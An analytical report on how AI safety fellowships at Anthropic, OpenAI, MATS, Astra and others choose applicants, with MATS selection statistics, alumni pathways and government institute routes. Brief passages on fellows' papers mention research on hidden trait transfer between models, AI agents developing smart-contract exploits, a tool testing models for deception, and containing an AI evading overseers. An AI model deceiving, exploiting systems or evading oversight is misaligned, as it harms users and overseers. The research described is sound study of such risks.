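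The same comparison isn't yet possible for OpenAI because the company didn't name any mentors in its announcement. Constellation identifies two OpenAI researchers as mentors in the company's fellowship, but two people are too few for a meaningful percentage.

MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* lists 18 mentors from OpenAI, more than the 11 in Anthropic's stream. MATS calls the list tentative, so some of the 18 may never take a fellow, and the page doesn't give a date or cohort. Most fellows in the stream would work closely with one or two of the mentors on a project that fits research already under way.

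The two programmes also look for similar people. OpenAI's announcement puts "research ability, technical judgment, and execution" ahead of credentials. The MATS stream requires strong research ability, technical judgment and the capacity to carry out a substantial project, and its examples of such a project are the same as OpenAI's, plus working software. The wording is so similar that probably either one description was based on the other or the same people wrote both. Someone who suited one programme would probably suit the other, even if the mentors were different.

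OpenAI researchers, like Anthropic's, seem to have been involved in MATS mentoring before their employer opened its own programme. MATS listed OpenAI among the organisations whose researchers would pitch projects in its summer 2026 joint stream. Applications for that summer closed on January 18, 11 weeks before OpenAI announced its fellowship. OpenAI had already funded graduate students through its superalignment grants, though, so MATS wasn't its only earlier contact with newcomers.

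If OpenAI's fellowship draws its mentors from the same safety staff, they probably overlap heavily with the 18. The overlap could still be small, because the fellowship is also open to social scientists, who might need different supervisors.

### Whether shared mentors mean a shared origin

Anthropic's safety fellowship fails the mentor test, but this is weaker evidence about the fellowship's origins than it first appears, because the mentors in question are Anthropic employees. Anthropic could run the fellowship with the same 15 mentors if MATS closed, and most of them might well be working at an AI company even if MATS had never existed.

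Their careers support this to some extent. MATS gives short biographies of the 29 mentors in its Anthropic and OpenAI streams. Nine mention doctoral research or an academic post, in subjects including computer science, systems biology and theoretical neuroscience. Others came from technology companies. Carlini worked at Google DeepMind, and one of OpenAI's mentors was a core developer of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. None of the 29 biographies mentions effective altruism or a past MATS fellowship.

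Some mentors had earlier ties to AI safety organisations. Roger worked at Redwood Research. Fish co-founded Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, directed a student AI safety group at Harvard, and two of OpenAI's other mentors came from UK AISI. Many of the biographies are only a sentence or two long, so they may omit other such ties or other university posts.

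Having trained in an EA-founded programme is better evidence of a mentor's lineage than teaching in one now. Of the 15 mentors on Anthropic's January list, Panickssery clearly trained in one. Others may have too, but the known number is far below the nine who also mentor at MATS. It could grow, since Anthropic still hires from MATS and today's recruits will be senior enough to mentor in a few years.

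The labs may also have influenced MATS. The programme began with one mentor, who worked at a nonprofit at the time, and now has whole streams staffed by researchers from two of the largest AI companies, who propose projects that fit their employers' work. The overlap may therefore show that an EA-founded programme has come to depend partly on the labs. That would make MATS less separate from industry without making Anthropic's fellowship any closer to effective altruism. The order of events doesn't rule this out, because Hubinger's move to Anthropic gave each organisation a presence in the other.

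The mentors, however, move between labs and keep working on similar problems, so their contacts don't belong to any one employer. McAleer and Nasr left OpenAI and later joined the MATS stream that Anthropic now runs. Korbak went from Anthropic to UK AISI and then to OpenAI. A newcomer who impressed any of them at MATS could have benefited at more than one employer. Selection networks work this way, and nobody in them needs to have a view about effective altruism.

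For applicants, the main drawback of shared mentors is that a second application may not be judged independently of the first. Suppose someone has a 3% chance at each of two fellowships. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one offer is 5.9%. If the same researchers judge both applications by the same standards, it could stay close to 3%. The true figure is probably in between, since the competition differs each time and an interview can go badly by chance. But people whose work doesn't appeal to the nine shared mentors would do better to apply next to a programme with different ones.

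## How applicants are chosen and what prior contact with the field is worth

Anthropic, OpenAI, Astra and MATS all start with a written application and ask for referees. They differ more in the later steps, which MATS describes in detail and OpenAI has hardly described.

| Step | Anthropic, safety track | OpenAI | Astra | MATS, empirical research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | CV, work samples, reasons for interest | Online form | Online form | Background, short answers, 20-minute reasoning test |
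| References | Checked at the first step | Contacts required | Constellation encourages a referee from its network | Two names at the start, contacted later and only for some |
| Coding test | Technical assessments | Not announced | A CodeSignal round | Three to five hours |
| Interviews | Technical interviews, then a research discussion | Not announced | Unclear | Depends on the mentor |
| Work trial | Not announced | Not announced | Unclear | Depends on the mentor |

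Built In is the source for the contents of Anthropic's form. The evidence for Astra's coding test is a single EA Forum comment, in which someone asked whether anybody had heard back after "the codesignal round". The comment appears under the call for applicants, posted by a user named bruce. CodeSignal sells standardised coding tests. MATS has used them too, so practising for one programme's test may help with the other's.

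The MATS column describes the cohort that starts in January 2027. According to MATS, applicants who get past the form and want to do experimental research take one or two tests of programming and research judgement, then choose streams. Mentors rank the applicants they want, often after an interview or a work test. Applicants rank the streams, and a matching process combines both sets of rankings into a single offer.

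Neel Nanda's stream has the longest work trial. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) planned to put about 32 of his applicants through a five-week online programme and then take about eight of them for the full 12 weeks. A trial this long lets someone without a well-known referee show what they can do, if they can spare five weeks.

Anthropic may be giving references less weight. It checks them at the start on its safety track, but for the economics and policy track it lists a form, assessments and interviews, and says it may ask for references later. An applicant to that track whose referees are unknown in the field can therefore pass the assessments first. Anthropic may have made the change when it took over the applications from Constellation, or it may want different checks for economists.

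### Credentials and motives

Both labs put ability ahead of credentials. Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers, and that successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. When it launched the programme in 2024, Anthropic called earlier exposure to AI safety research valuable but said it was just as interested in people new to the field. OpenAI's announcement lists no required degree.

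Anthropic has been more particular about applicants' motives. In January 2026, it invited people to apply "regardless of previous experience", but its description of a good candidate began with a wish to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Anthropic kept that item in its March posting, but since April has applied it only to the safety track.

The idea still appears in recruitment for the other tracks. In September, USC Viterbi told its students that applicants needed strong Python skills and an interest in Anthropic's mission of reducing the potentially catastrophic consequences of advanced AI. The wording was the university's, and an interest in a company's mission is easier to show than a personal motivation. OpenAI asked only for people interested in safety questions.

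MATS asks for more commitment than either lab. It says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it welcomes all levels of experience and that applicants need no background in AI safety. But its advice page, *How to get into MATS*, says that they "should already be familiar with AI risk models". There MATS also says it wants people who are committed to reducing catastrophic risk, and recommends connecting with the alignment community and publishing work to build good references. It points readers to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, and to the EA Opportunities Board.

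None of this requires joining a movement, but people who have spent a year in a reading group on AI risk will have practised explaining their worries about it in the terms reviewers expect. Newcomers can catch up by reading if they know they need to.

### The 2,200 applications to MATS for summer 2026

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned set of web pages dated May 10, is the best evidence on how any of these programmes chooses people. Its author had application records and mentors' ratings from several cohorts and wanted to improve selection for autumn 2026, so it was probably internal work by or for MATS.

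MATS has confirmed the outline. It planned for 120 fellows that summer, and its applicant guide describes a general form followed by reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews. MATS also says it selects 4–7% of applicants, which is consistent with the 5.7% in the analysis. It does not appear to have published the scoring formula or the findings about what predicts success, so the unsigned pages are the only source for both.

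The pages also contain some mistakes. One sentence describes government referees as a disadvantage to applicants, although the table above it shows a small advantage. The tables are probably more reliable.

| How far applicants got | Number | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
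| Went on to a work test, an interview or a ranking | 519 | 23.6% |
| Won a place on at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did the first screen, which removed a tenth of the applicants. Language models scored the second stage against written rubrics, and that stage removed about 60% of the rest. These counts imply that two-thirds of the people who didn't get an offer never reached the streams. The streams made the final choices and put 63 people on a waiting list. MATS forbids applicants to use language models unless a particular test allows it.

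MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The rate rose slightly in 2026, even though the pool was much larger than the previous cohort's 1,296 completed applications. The rate also varied by subject. About 6.4% of people who chose empirical research got an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy, though applicants could choose several subjects and an offer counted under each.

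### How the score treats experience

For empirical research, the second-stage score combined three ratings:

**Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills**

Half of the technical rating came from machine learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. "Relevance" was 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly related to the streams they wanted to join, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant.

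Suppose that three applicants each score 8 on everything and differ only in relevance:

| Experience | Research part | Technical part | Soft skills part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.50 × 8 × 1.0 = 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| Adjacent | 0.50 × 8 × 0.85 = 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Distant | 0.50 × 8 × 0.60 = 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

The distant applicant loses a fifth of the total score because their research, though equally good, was on a different subject. To make up the difference through research alone, they would need a research rating two-thirds higher than the direct applicant's. The 8s are only an illustration, since empirical applicants who reached the streams averaged about 2.5, but the proportions are the same at any level.

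The formula rewards closeness to a subject, which isn't the same as knowing people in AI safety. A doctoral student who trains language models at a university might well count as direct or adjacent without having met anyone in the field, while a chemist would probably count as distant. The two overlap more for subjects that hardly anyone studies outside AI safety. For example, direct experience of containing an AI system that is trying to evade its overseers is hard to get outside the field.

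The formula's weights were chosen by judgement. The author later tested other values for the two relevance discounts and found that none predicted the streams' choices noticeably better. This shows that mentors prefer people with relevant experience, but not whether those people go on to do better research.

Even the streams' choices among the applicants who reached them were hard to predict from the score. A randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen one whom no stream ranked about 68% of the time. The score did well across the whole pool, largely because people with low scores never reached the streams.

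Selection criteria also differed by stream. Those studying the inner workings of models favoured mathematics and research experience, while those working on control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes a similar experience from an earlier applicant, when mentors ran more of the process themselves. The applicant reports interviewing with 12 mentors and receiving offers from five, an unusually successful result.

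### What a referee from the field is worth

Applicants to MATS could name up to two referees. A language model sorted the referees by employer, and the author compared how often the streams ranked people with each type:

| Referee's background | Applicants with such a referee | Share whom a stream ranked |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% |
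| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% |
| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% |

Selection was most strongly linked to having a referee from an AI safety organisation. Streams ranked only 7.2% of applicants without one. That figure slightly exaggerates the gap because it includes 412 people with no referee on record, many of whom had probably dropped out or failed early. Excluding them raises it to 8.9%, and applicants with a safety referee were still ranked at more than twice that rate.

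But most of the people whom a stream ranked (140 of 189) had no such referee. The link was weaker among empirical applicants who had already reached the streams, so part of the advantage seems to come from the other strengths of people who have worked at these organisations.

In the only available comparison, which covers 86 fellows from the cohort before summer 2026, mentors gave an average rating of 7.65 to the 32 fellows who had a safety referee and 7.31 to the rest. The difference is small, and having a safety referee is no longer a useful predictor of the rating once the scores from MATS's own reviewers are taken into account. The ratings are also partly circular, because two of the four qualities that mentors rated were knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, which someone from the field should find easier to show.

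The nine fellows who had a referee from a science outside AI averaged 7.90, the highest of any group. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result is what one would expect if applicants with unfamiliar referees had to be better in other ways to get in.

### Why the coding test is harder to judge

The analysis found that in each of the three cohorts before summer 2026, a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score on the CodeSignal coding test than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. Among participants, however, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect positive one.

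The author concluded that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight. That seems premature, because the correlations cover only people who got in, most of whom presumably code well. A test that usefully rejects weak programmers can still fail to separate the good from the very good. The same problem applies to every comparison here between selection and later ratings, including the one for referees.

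Some evidence also favours the coding test, though the numbers are small. In summer 2026, MATS sent 14 people to the streams because their coding scores were in the top tenth, although their overall scores were too low to qualify. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 people who had only just qualified in the normal way.

Nanda's trial gave different results from the formula too. Twenty-three of his trainees were also in the main pool. Fourteen of them failed the second stage, but eight of those 14 still ended up on a stream's list, mostly through his separate process.

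A coding test is probably the step that depends least on whom an applicant knows, because anyone can practise for it and a reviewer recognising a name doesn't change the result. The author proposed giving the test less weight and showing the streams more prominently which applicants had an AI safety referee, which he or she described as an easy way to tell whether a person is in the field. Together, these changes would make MATS harder to enter from outside the field. MATS has kept a coding assessment for January 2027.

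### Motivation, past programmes and second attempts

MATS also tried to measure motivation. It asked applicants to put a list of AI risks in order and scored their answers out of 100 against a reference order. Streams ranked 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8% of those who scored in the bottom fifth. Most of this difference arose before applicants reached the streams.

Such a question partly tests whether an applicant shares the field's priorities. For example, an applicant whose considered opinion is that surveillance matters more than loss of control could lose marks if the reference order is the reverse. The question also favours people who have read the usual arguments, although these are free to read and require no contacts in the field.

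The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants listed, such as courses and research programmes, barely predicted whether a stream ranked them. A ranked applicant had a higher count than an unranked one only 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Length of involvement was a slightly better predictor, at about 60%. Both figures should be higher if MATS simply rewarded prior involvement in the field. But the count treats a weekend course the same as a year of research, and a fault in the form corrupted the data on which programmes people had attended.

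Streams ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Repeat applicants made up about a quarter of the pool but 45% of those ranked. Some must have improved since they last applied, and those with little chance of success may not have tried again. Repeat applicants had also seen the form before, which is a kind of access, though an applicant can get it from one unsuccessful application.

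### How much of this applies to the labs

Nobody outside the companies can check whether Anthropic and OpenAI choose people in a similar way. Neither lab appears to have published:

- how many people applied to each cohort, or what share got in
- how many applicants each stage removed
- how it scores applications, including any discount for experience in another subject
- how much references count, and whether referees from AI safety organisations count for more
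- whether test scores predict how well fellows do

Anthropic has at least named its selection stages and described the people it wants. OpenAI hasn't announced its stages. As far as is known, Constellation hasn't released comparable figures for Astra either.

Anthropic designed a take-home test for applicants to the joint MATS stream in which its researchers mentored. Among the 87 people with results, the MATS score was almost uncorrelated with performance on that test (0.05). All 87 had already done well on the MATS score, which makes a relationship harder to detect. But if Anthropic relies on similar tests for its own fellowship, it may choose rather different people from those who score highest under the MATS formula, even with the same mentors.

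### Whether the rules reward skill or access

The case that MATS selects for skill is fairly strong. Research ability has the largest weight in the MATS formula, and a mentor with 12 weeks to supervise a project has good reason to prefer someone who can start straight away. A referee at an AI safety organisation has often watched the applicant do similar work, so the reference may be more informative. Three-quarters of the people whom streams ranked had no such referee, and a long list of past activities hardly helped. Some people in the field have complained that recent MATS fellows know too little about why AI might be dangerous, which suggests that the programme doesn't admit only insiders.

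One argument that access matters is that applicants usually get both direct experience and a referee in the field from a previous placement, and places are scarce. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni with 123 respondents, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with providing professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The survey attracted the more engaged alumni, but the results suggest that one placement provides much of what applicants need for the next.

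It is also unclear whether reviewers can recognise the best researchers. In three earlier cohorts, the information in applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. The project and the mentor probably account for much of the rest. When predictions are this uncertain, reviewers can favour what is familiar without noticing, and they will seldom learn from the outcome that they were wrong.

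Both readings are probably right about MATS, because a placement in the field gives people both skill and contacts. Contacts alone seem to explain only part of the twofold gap between applicants with and without a safety referee, since some of it reflects ability. For a physicist or a chemist, the discount for distant experience may be the bigger obstacle. It applies however good their research was, and before any mentor has seen it.

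## Whether the same people enter by both routes

A fellowship can mark down a chemist's experience only if the chemist has heard of it and applied. Wide advertising broadens the range of people who hear about a programme, and usually the range of people who apply, but it may do little to change who gets in.

Suppose a fellowship with 20 places has always advertised through AI safety newsletters and student groups, and all its fellows have come from there. It then adds university careers pages and the technology press:

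| | From the field's own channels | From the new channels | New channels' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard about it | 1,000 | 49,000 | 98% |
| Applied | 400 | 1,600 | 80% |
| Got in | 16 | 4 | 20% |

The sponsor could truthfully report that four-fifths of its applicants came from outside the field, even though only a fifth of its fellows did. The newcomers' success rate here is 0.25%, compared with 4% for other applicants. The newcomers may have had less relevant experience or referees nobody recognised. But some may also have come across an advertisement by chance and applied without much thought, in which case their low success rate wouldn't mean that the selection was unfair.

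### Where the labs advertise

Anthropic posted the announcement of its pilot fellowship in December 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write. Most people who read it there probably already knew something about AI risk.

The EA Opportunities Board, part of the effective altruism movement's main website, has listed Anthropic's fellowship (*AI Safety Fellow*) and OpenAI's (*Safety Fellowship*). It files both under "direct high impact on an important cause", and it also promotes a newsletter with 60,000 subscribers. The OpenAI entry carries a note that AI generated the text, so the board may have collected the postings itself, without either company asking. The listings are therefore limited evidence of targeted recruitment.

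The University of Chicago lists Anthropic's programme for graduate students as a way to develop "AI research and engineering talent", and mentions the stipend, computing budget and shared offices. The University of Southern California advertised it to engineering students in similar terms. These pages make the fellowship look like a well-paid research placement, whereas the EA board makes it look like a way to do good, so the two routes probably attract somewhat different applicants.

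The general technology press has also publicised the programme. The Rundown AI carried the safety posting on its job board. In June 2026, Built In told readers that they needed no publications or machine learning experience, but that a work history related to their chosen track and a strong background in computing, mathematics or physics would improve their chances.

OpenAI's fellowship has had only one application round, so fewer places have had time to list it. The clearest example of publicity beyond the EA board is The Next Web's news coverage.

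Neither lab appears to have published how many applicants came from each of these places, but MATS has some information for one of its earlier rounds. The largest source of applicants was personal recommendation, followed by posts on X, the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and AI safety student groups. The courses, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and the student groups are all part of the field or close to it, and the posts on X probably spread mainly among people who follow AI researchers. About half of the people MATS accepted were students and half were working professionals, so relying on these channels didn't restrict it to people at university.

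Some programmes pay for personal recommendations. Pivotal advertised its summer 2026 fellowship on the EA Forum and offered $1,000 to anyone who recommended a person it later accepted. People with no connection to the programme could also claim the money, but only if they heard about the offer.

### What 647 alumni profiles show

One study has measured how often people move between fellowships. It used the LinkedIn profiles of 647 past and current participants in nine programmes, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. Each profile was read by hand to record which other fellowships the person listed.

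| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

Seven out of eight people listed no earlier fellowship. The author concluded that these programmes mostly take people from outside the usual sequence of fellowships, which is evidence against a small group circulating among them.

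ERA seems to be an earlier step for many people and MATS a later one. ERA's participants were twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, and the reverse was true of MATS. Thirteen people had links to both ERA and GovAI, and six to both ERA and MATS. MATS also had 13 links with SPAR, a part-time research programme held mostly online, and seven with ARENA, a technical course.

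A lab fellowship would probably resemble MATS more than ERA, because it pays more than either and people tend to move towards better-paid and more prestigious programmes. If Anthropic's 200 fellows had the same history as the MATS alumni, about 30 of them would have done an earlier fellowship. This is a guess, because the study left out both labs' programmes and Astra.

The study also covers only between a third and a half of the nine programmes' alumni, by its author's estimate, because it includes only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. People who have left AI safety are more likely to drop the fellowship from their profile and less likely to have done a second one, so their absence would make repeat fellowships look too common. But people often leave less competitive programmes off their profiles, which would make earlier participation look too rare. Some of the people in the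 study were still doing their fellowship, so they hadn't had time to do another.

The larger problem is that the 12.4% counts only programmes. Someone who ran a university AI safety group for three years and then joined MATS would count as having no earlier fellowship, just like a physicist who had never met anyone in the field. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* shows what such a count can miss. One fellow had a doctorate in theoretical computer science and had since taken part in SPAR and ARENA. Another had led the student AI safety group at the University of Pennsylvania, which would not be counted because it is not a fellowship. A third had worked at NATO headquarters and the semiconductor company ASML, and the biography lists no earlier contact with AI safety.

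### Sixteen Anthropic fellows

Anthropic doesn't appear to publish a list of its fellows, but it marks many of them in the bylines of their papers. Seven projects name 16 fellows between them:

- Six worked on reasoning. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found simple tasks on which some models become less accurate when they reason for longer.
- Two worked on the transfer of hidden traits between models, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated with the owls.
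- Two tested whether AI agents could steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agents built by Xiao, Killian and colleagues developed exploits worth $4.6 million.
- Two taught models about their intended values before the usual alignment training, as Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, describe.
- Two, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, produced an open tool for tracing a model's internal steps, according to Anthropic.
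- One compared how different companies' models handle conflicts between values. This was Jifan Zhang, the first author of Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*.
- One tested whether models can judge research proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, found that the models did worse than experienced researchers.

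A search of these people's biographies and of MATS's own records for any earlier AI safety fellowship, course or student group gives the following count:

| What the records list | Fellows | Number |
|---|---|---|
| MATS before the Anthropic fellowship | Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler | 2 |
| MATS, but the order is unclear | Xiao, Killian | 2 |
| No earlier AI safety programme | Gema | 1 |
| Missing: no biography or programme record | Arditi, Baig, Chen, Fraser-Taliente, Hägele, Hanna, Le, Li, Piotrowski, Wichers, Zhang | 11 |

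MATS names Alex Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler as its fellows on a paper they wrote with colleagues about confining a model's abilities to chosen parts of its network. The computer science bibliography dblp dates the paper to 2024, before Anthropic's first cohort began in March 2025.

Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian are harder to classify. The byline on Anthropic's website gives both the joint affiliation "MATS and the Anthropic Fellows program", which could mean that each took part in both programmes or that one came from each. MATS's record of the paper by Xiao and colleagues names only Xiao as a MATS fellow, which favours the second reading. If Xiao did take part in both, neither source gives the order, so the two may have overlapped.

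Neither Aryo Pradipta Gema's own biography nor MATS's records show that he took part in an earlier programme. According to his website, which covers the years up to December 2024, he was a doctoral student in biomedical AI at Edinburgh, had worked as a data scientist in Jakarta and Paris, and gave talks on language models for medicine. The University of Edinburgh's more recent *Aryo Gema* places his research between AI safety and healthcare. He seems to have entered AI safety through Anthropic's fellowship, or at least around that time.

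MATS's records can identify only people who went to MATS, so anyone who came from elsewhere was much more likely to be among the 11 missing cases. This count therefore shouldn't be read as four MATS fellows out of five. It gives only a range. At least two of the 16 (13%) had done an earlier programme, and if all 11 missing people had too, the figure would be at least 13 (81%). Counting Xiao and Killian as well would raise it to 15 (94%).

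Even Gema's case is not certain, because biographies leave things out. *Alex Cloud*, on MATS's own website, mentions his doctorate in statistics and his work at Riot Games and Amazon, but not that he was a MATS fellow. Other people's biographies surely omit briefer involvement, such as a reading group or a weekend course.

The sample also excludes the third or so of Anthropic's fellows who have not published work from their placement. People with more research experience probably publish sooner, and some will have got that experience at MATS or a similar programme, which would push the count up. Eight of the 16 fellows in the sample worked on the two papers published in July 2025, only four months after the first cohort began, so they almost certainly belonged to it. The first cohort is therefore half of the sample but less than a tenth of all fellows. Anthropic has since opened the programme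 to engineers on four other tracks, and their histories may be quite different.

Someone could make a larger count fairly easily by writing to each fellow and asking. Anthropic has listed more than 30 articles on its Alignment Science Blog since July 2025, and the bylines usually identify the fellows.

### People who have done both

Cloud's career shows why it matters which programme came first. He moved from industry to MATS, then to Anthropic's fellowship, and then to a job at the company. The fellowship helped him become an Anthropic researcher, but MATS had already brought him into AI safety. Someone like Gema may have entered the field through the fellowship itself.

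Pivotal lists Anthropic's fellowship, UK AISI, GovAI and Google DeepMind among the places its 129 alumni have gone on to, but it doesn't say how many went to each.

People also move between the other programmes after being in student groups. Anderson directed the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative as an undergraduate, then held a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago, and is now a MATS fellow. One Astra fellow had been president of Cornell's effective altruism group, a software engineer at Google and a MATS fellow. Such paths may be less common than these examples suggest, because people who have been through several programmes are also more likely to have a website that lists them.

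There are examples of the opposite kind. *Asvin G*, a profile on the Foresight Institute's website, describes Gothandaraman, a number theorist who took a doctorate in 2023, held research posts in Jerusalem, Los Angeles, Toronto and Princeton, and was an Anthropic fellow from November 2025 to March 2026. The profile lists no earlier AI safety programme. This case is not among the 16 because it came from a personal profile, not a published project, but it supports Anthropic's statement that it takes people from mathematics and physics.

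The two kinds of fellow mix quickly once they arrive. According to dblp, Gema co-authored a paper with Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and Nina Panickssery in December 2025, on removing dangerous knowledge from models. Those three are former MATS fellows, so within a year of starting, Gema had the same collaborators as someone who had come through MATS. Almost every fellow would look like an insider if judged by their contacts at the end of a placement.

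Sometimes the programmes share a project as well as a person. The smart contracts paper counts as both MATS and Anthropic fellowship work. So does Petri, a tool that tests models for deception and other harmful behaviour. Anthropic says it developed Petri as part of its fellowship, and MATS lists Isha Gupta, who co-wrote the paper with Fronsdal and colleagues, as its fellow. Anthropic doesn't say which of the authors were its own fellows, so they are not in the sample of 16. Adding up the two programmes' papers to measure how much research fellowships produce would count both projects twice.

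### Applying to several programmes at once

yeedrag, a blogger who applied to seven AI safety programmes in the 2025–26 season, recorded how long each application took and what came of it:

| Programme | Hours spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 9 | Offer |
| MATS | 22 | Rejected after a work test |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 3 | Undecided |
| MARS, a mentoring programme that begins in Cambridge | 4 | Rejected in the second round |
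| Astra | 15.5, plus a coding test shared with MATS | Offer, accepted |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |

The applications total about 60 hours, but each one made the next easier. yeedrag found that most programmes asked similar questions, and so reused the answers written for MATS. MATS and Astra overlapped even more, since applicants could use the same coding score and references for both.

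MATS rejected yeedrag and Astra made an offer, although both applications had the same two references and the same perfect coding score. Astra also set a five-hour research assessment, in which applicants formed hypotheses, ran experiments and prepared a presentation, which may explain the different outcomes. The offer came from Scott Emmons, who is also on MATS's list of mentors for summer 2026, though yeedrag may never have applied to work with him there.

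The programmes share interviewers too. A researcher from IAPS, a policy institute with its own fellowship, conducted ERA's final interview. yeedrag thought the interview required a solid understanding of AI safety and of threats to human survival, which someone new to both would have found difficult.

An applicant can get into Astra and ERA without a referee from an AI safety organisation, as yeedrag did. One referee was a manager at an insurance company where yeedrag had tested AI systems for weaknesses during an internship, and the other was a professor who had supervised research on another subject. But yeedrag already had some connection to the field, having previously got into SPAR, and chose Astra partly to "return to Constellation".

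The blog post mentions Anthropic's fellowship only in a list of programmes that yeedrag had heard good things about but hadn't applied to, so at least one applicant thought of it as another option of the same kind. Only the operators could work out how many people apply to both Anthropic and MATS in the same season, by comparing their applicant lists. Constellation handles applications for both Anthropic's safety fellows and Astra, so it could compare those two lists from its own records.

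### What a survey would have to ask

Biographies will never answer the question properly, because people write them for employers. A short survey could, if it asked every applicant the same things:

- Where did you first hear about this programme, and did anyone encourage you to apply?
- Which AI safety fellowships, courses, reading groups and student groups had you taken part in before you applied, when, and for how many hours?
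- Had you belonged to an effective altruism group, attended one of the movement's events or received a grant from one of its funders?
- Does either of your referees work in AI safety, and how did you meet?
- Which other programmes did you apply to this year, and which made you an offer?
- What would you have done if every AI safety fellowship had rejected you?

The dates and hours would distinguish a weekend course from a year of research. The last question would help separate people the fellowship brought into the field from those who would have entered anyway. The answers would be guesses, but the alumni study has no data on this.

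A survey could also ask whether people consider themselves effective altruists, but that question should be optional and anonymous. Reviewers shouldn't see any of the answers, since applicants who thought their history affected their chances would have a reason to exaggerate or hide it.

The survey would have to include rejected applicants, because the share of fellows who had done an earlier programme means little without the same figure for applicants. The operator would need to publish the counts for each stage and track, and the number of people who didn't reply. The comparison would also have to account for work experience, so that a chemist with no machine learning research is not compared with a MATS fellow who has three papers.

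A survey of fellows alone would be quicker and would still show how many came from outside the field. OpenAI's first cohort runs until February 5, 2027, so the company could survey all of its fellows before then.

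## Government safety institutes: hiring, grants and borrowed fellowships

A government safety institute can bring newcomers into the field by hiring them, running its own fellowship, giving grants to outside teams that take on junior researchers, or letting its staff mentor in another organisation's fellowship. Who chooses the newcomers depends on the route. The institute reads the applications for its own jobs. If it gives a professor a grant, the professor usually picks the junior researchers, and if its staff mentor at MATS, MATS screens the applicants first.

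The British, Canadian and American institutes use these routes very differently:

| Route | UK AISI | Canadian AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring | Over 100 technical staff | Not an evident route for newcomers | Six teams, none hiring in September 2026 |
| Own fellowship | None apparent | Postdoctoral fellowships attached to grants | None apparent, though one team takes research associates |
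| Grants to outside teams | Alignment Project and Challenge Fund | C$27 million research programme | None apparent today |
| Mentoring in other fellowships | MATS and LASR Labs | None apparent | None apparent |

### Jobs at UK AISI

UK AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, describes jobs and mentions no fellowship. Applicants for technical posts send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments, and then have two to four interviews, including a conversation with the institute's leaders. The page doesn't list references as a step, whereas MATS, Anthropic and OpenAI all ask for referees at the start. UK AISI probably checks references before someone starts work, but by then a well-known referee has less influence over who gets the job.

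The eligibility rules are stricter in some ways than those of the fellowships. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsors their visas, which Anthropic does not do for its fellows. Staff in other posts must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or the right to stay in Britain indefinitely. Some posts also require security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence for the two lower levels and ten for the highest. A machine learning engineer in Brazil could therefore be eligible for one technical post but not another. These rules exclude many people, but for reasons unrelated to whom they know in AI safety.

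The institute's hiring is an independent route by the operator test, because the institute runs its own recruitment. But it is for people who can already do the work, so newcomers who aren't ready need somewhere to train first. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* mentions over 100 technical recruits, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

The British government has a 12-month AI fellowship, announced with $1 million from Meta. Its fellows build tools for public services, such as software to reduce planning delays. The fellowship is not a way into safety research, and UK AISI doesn't run it.

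### The red-team streams at MATS

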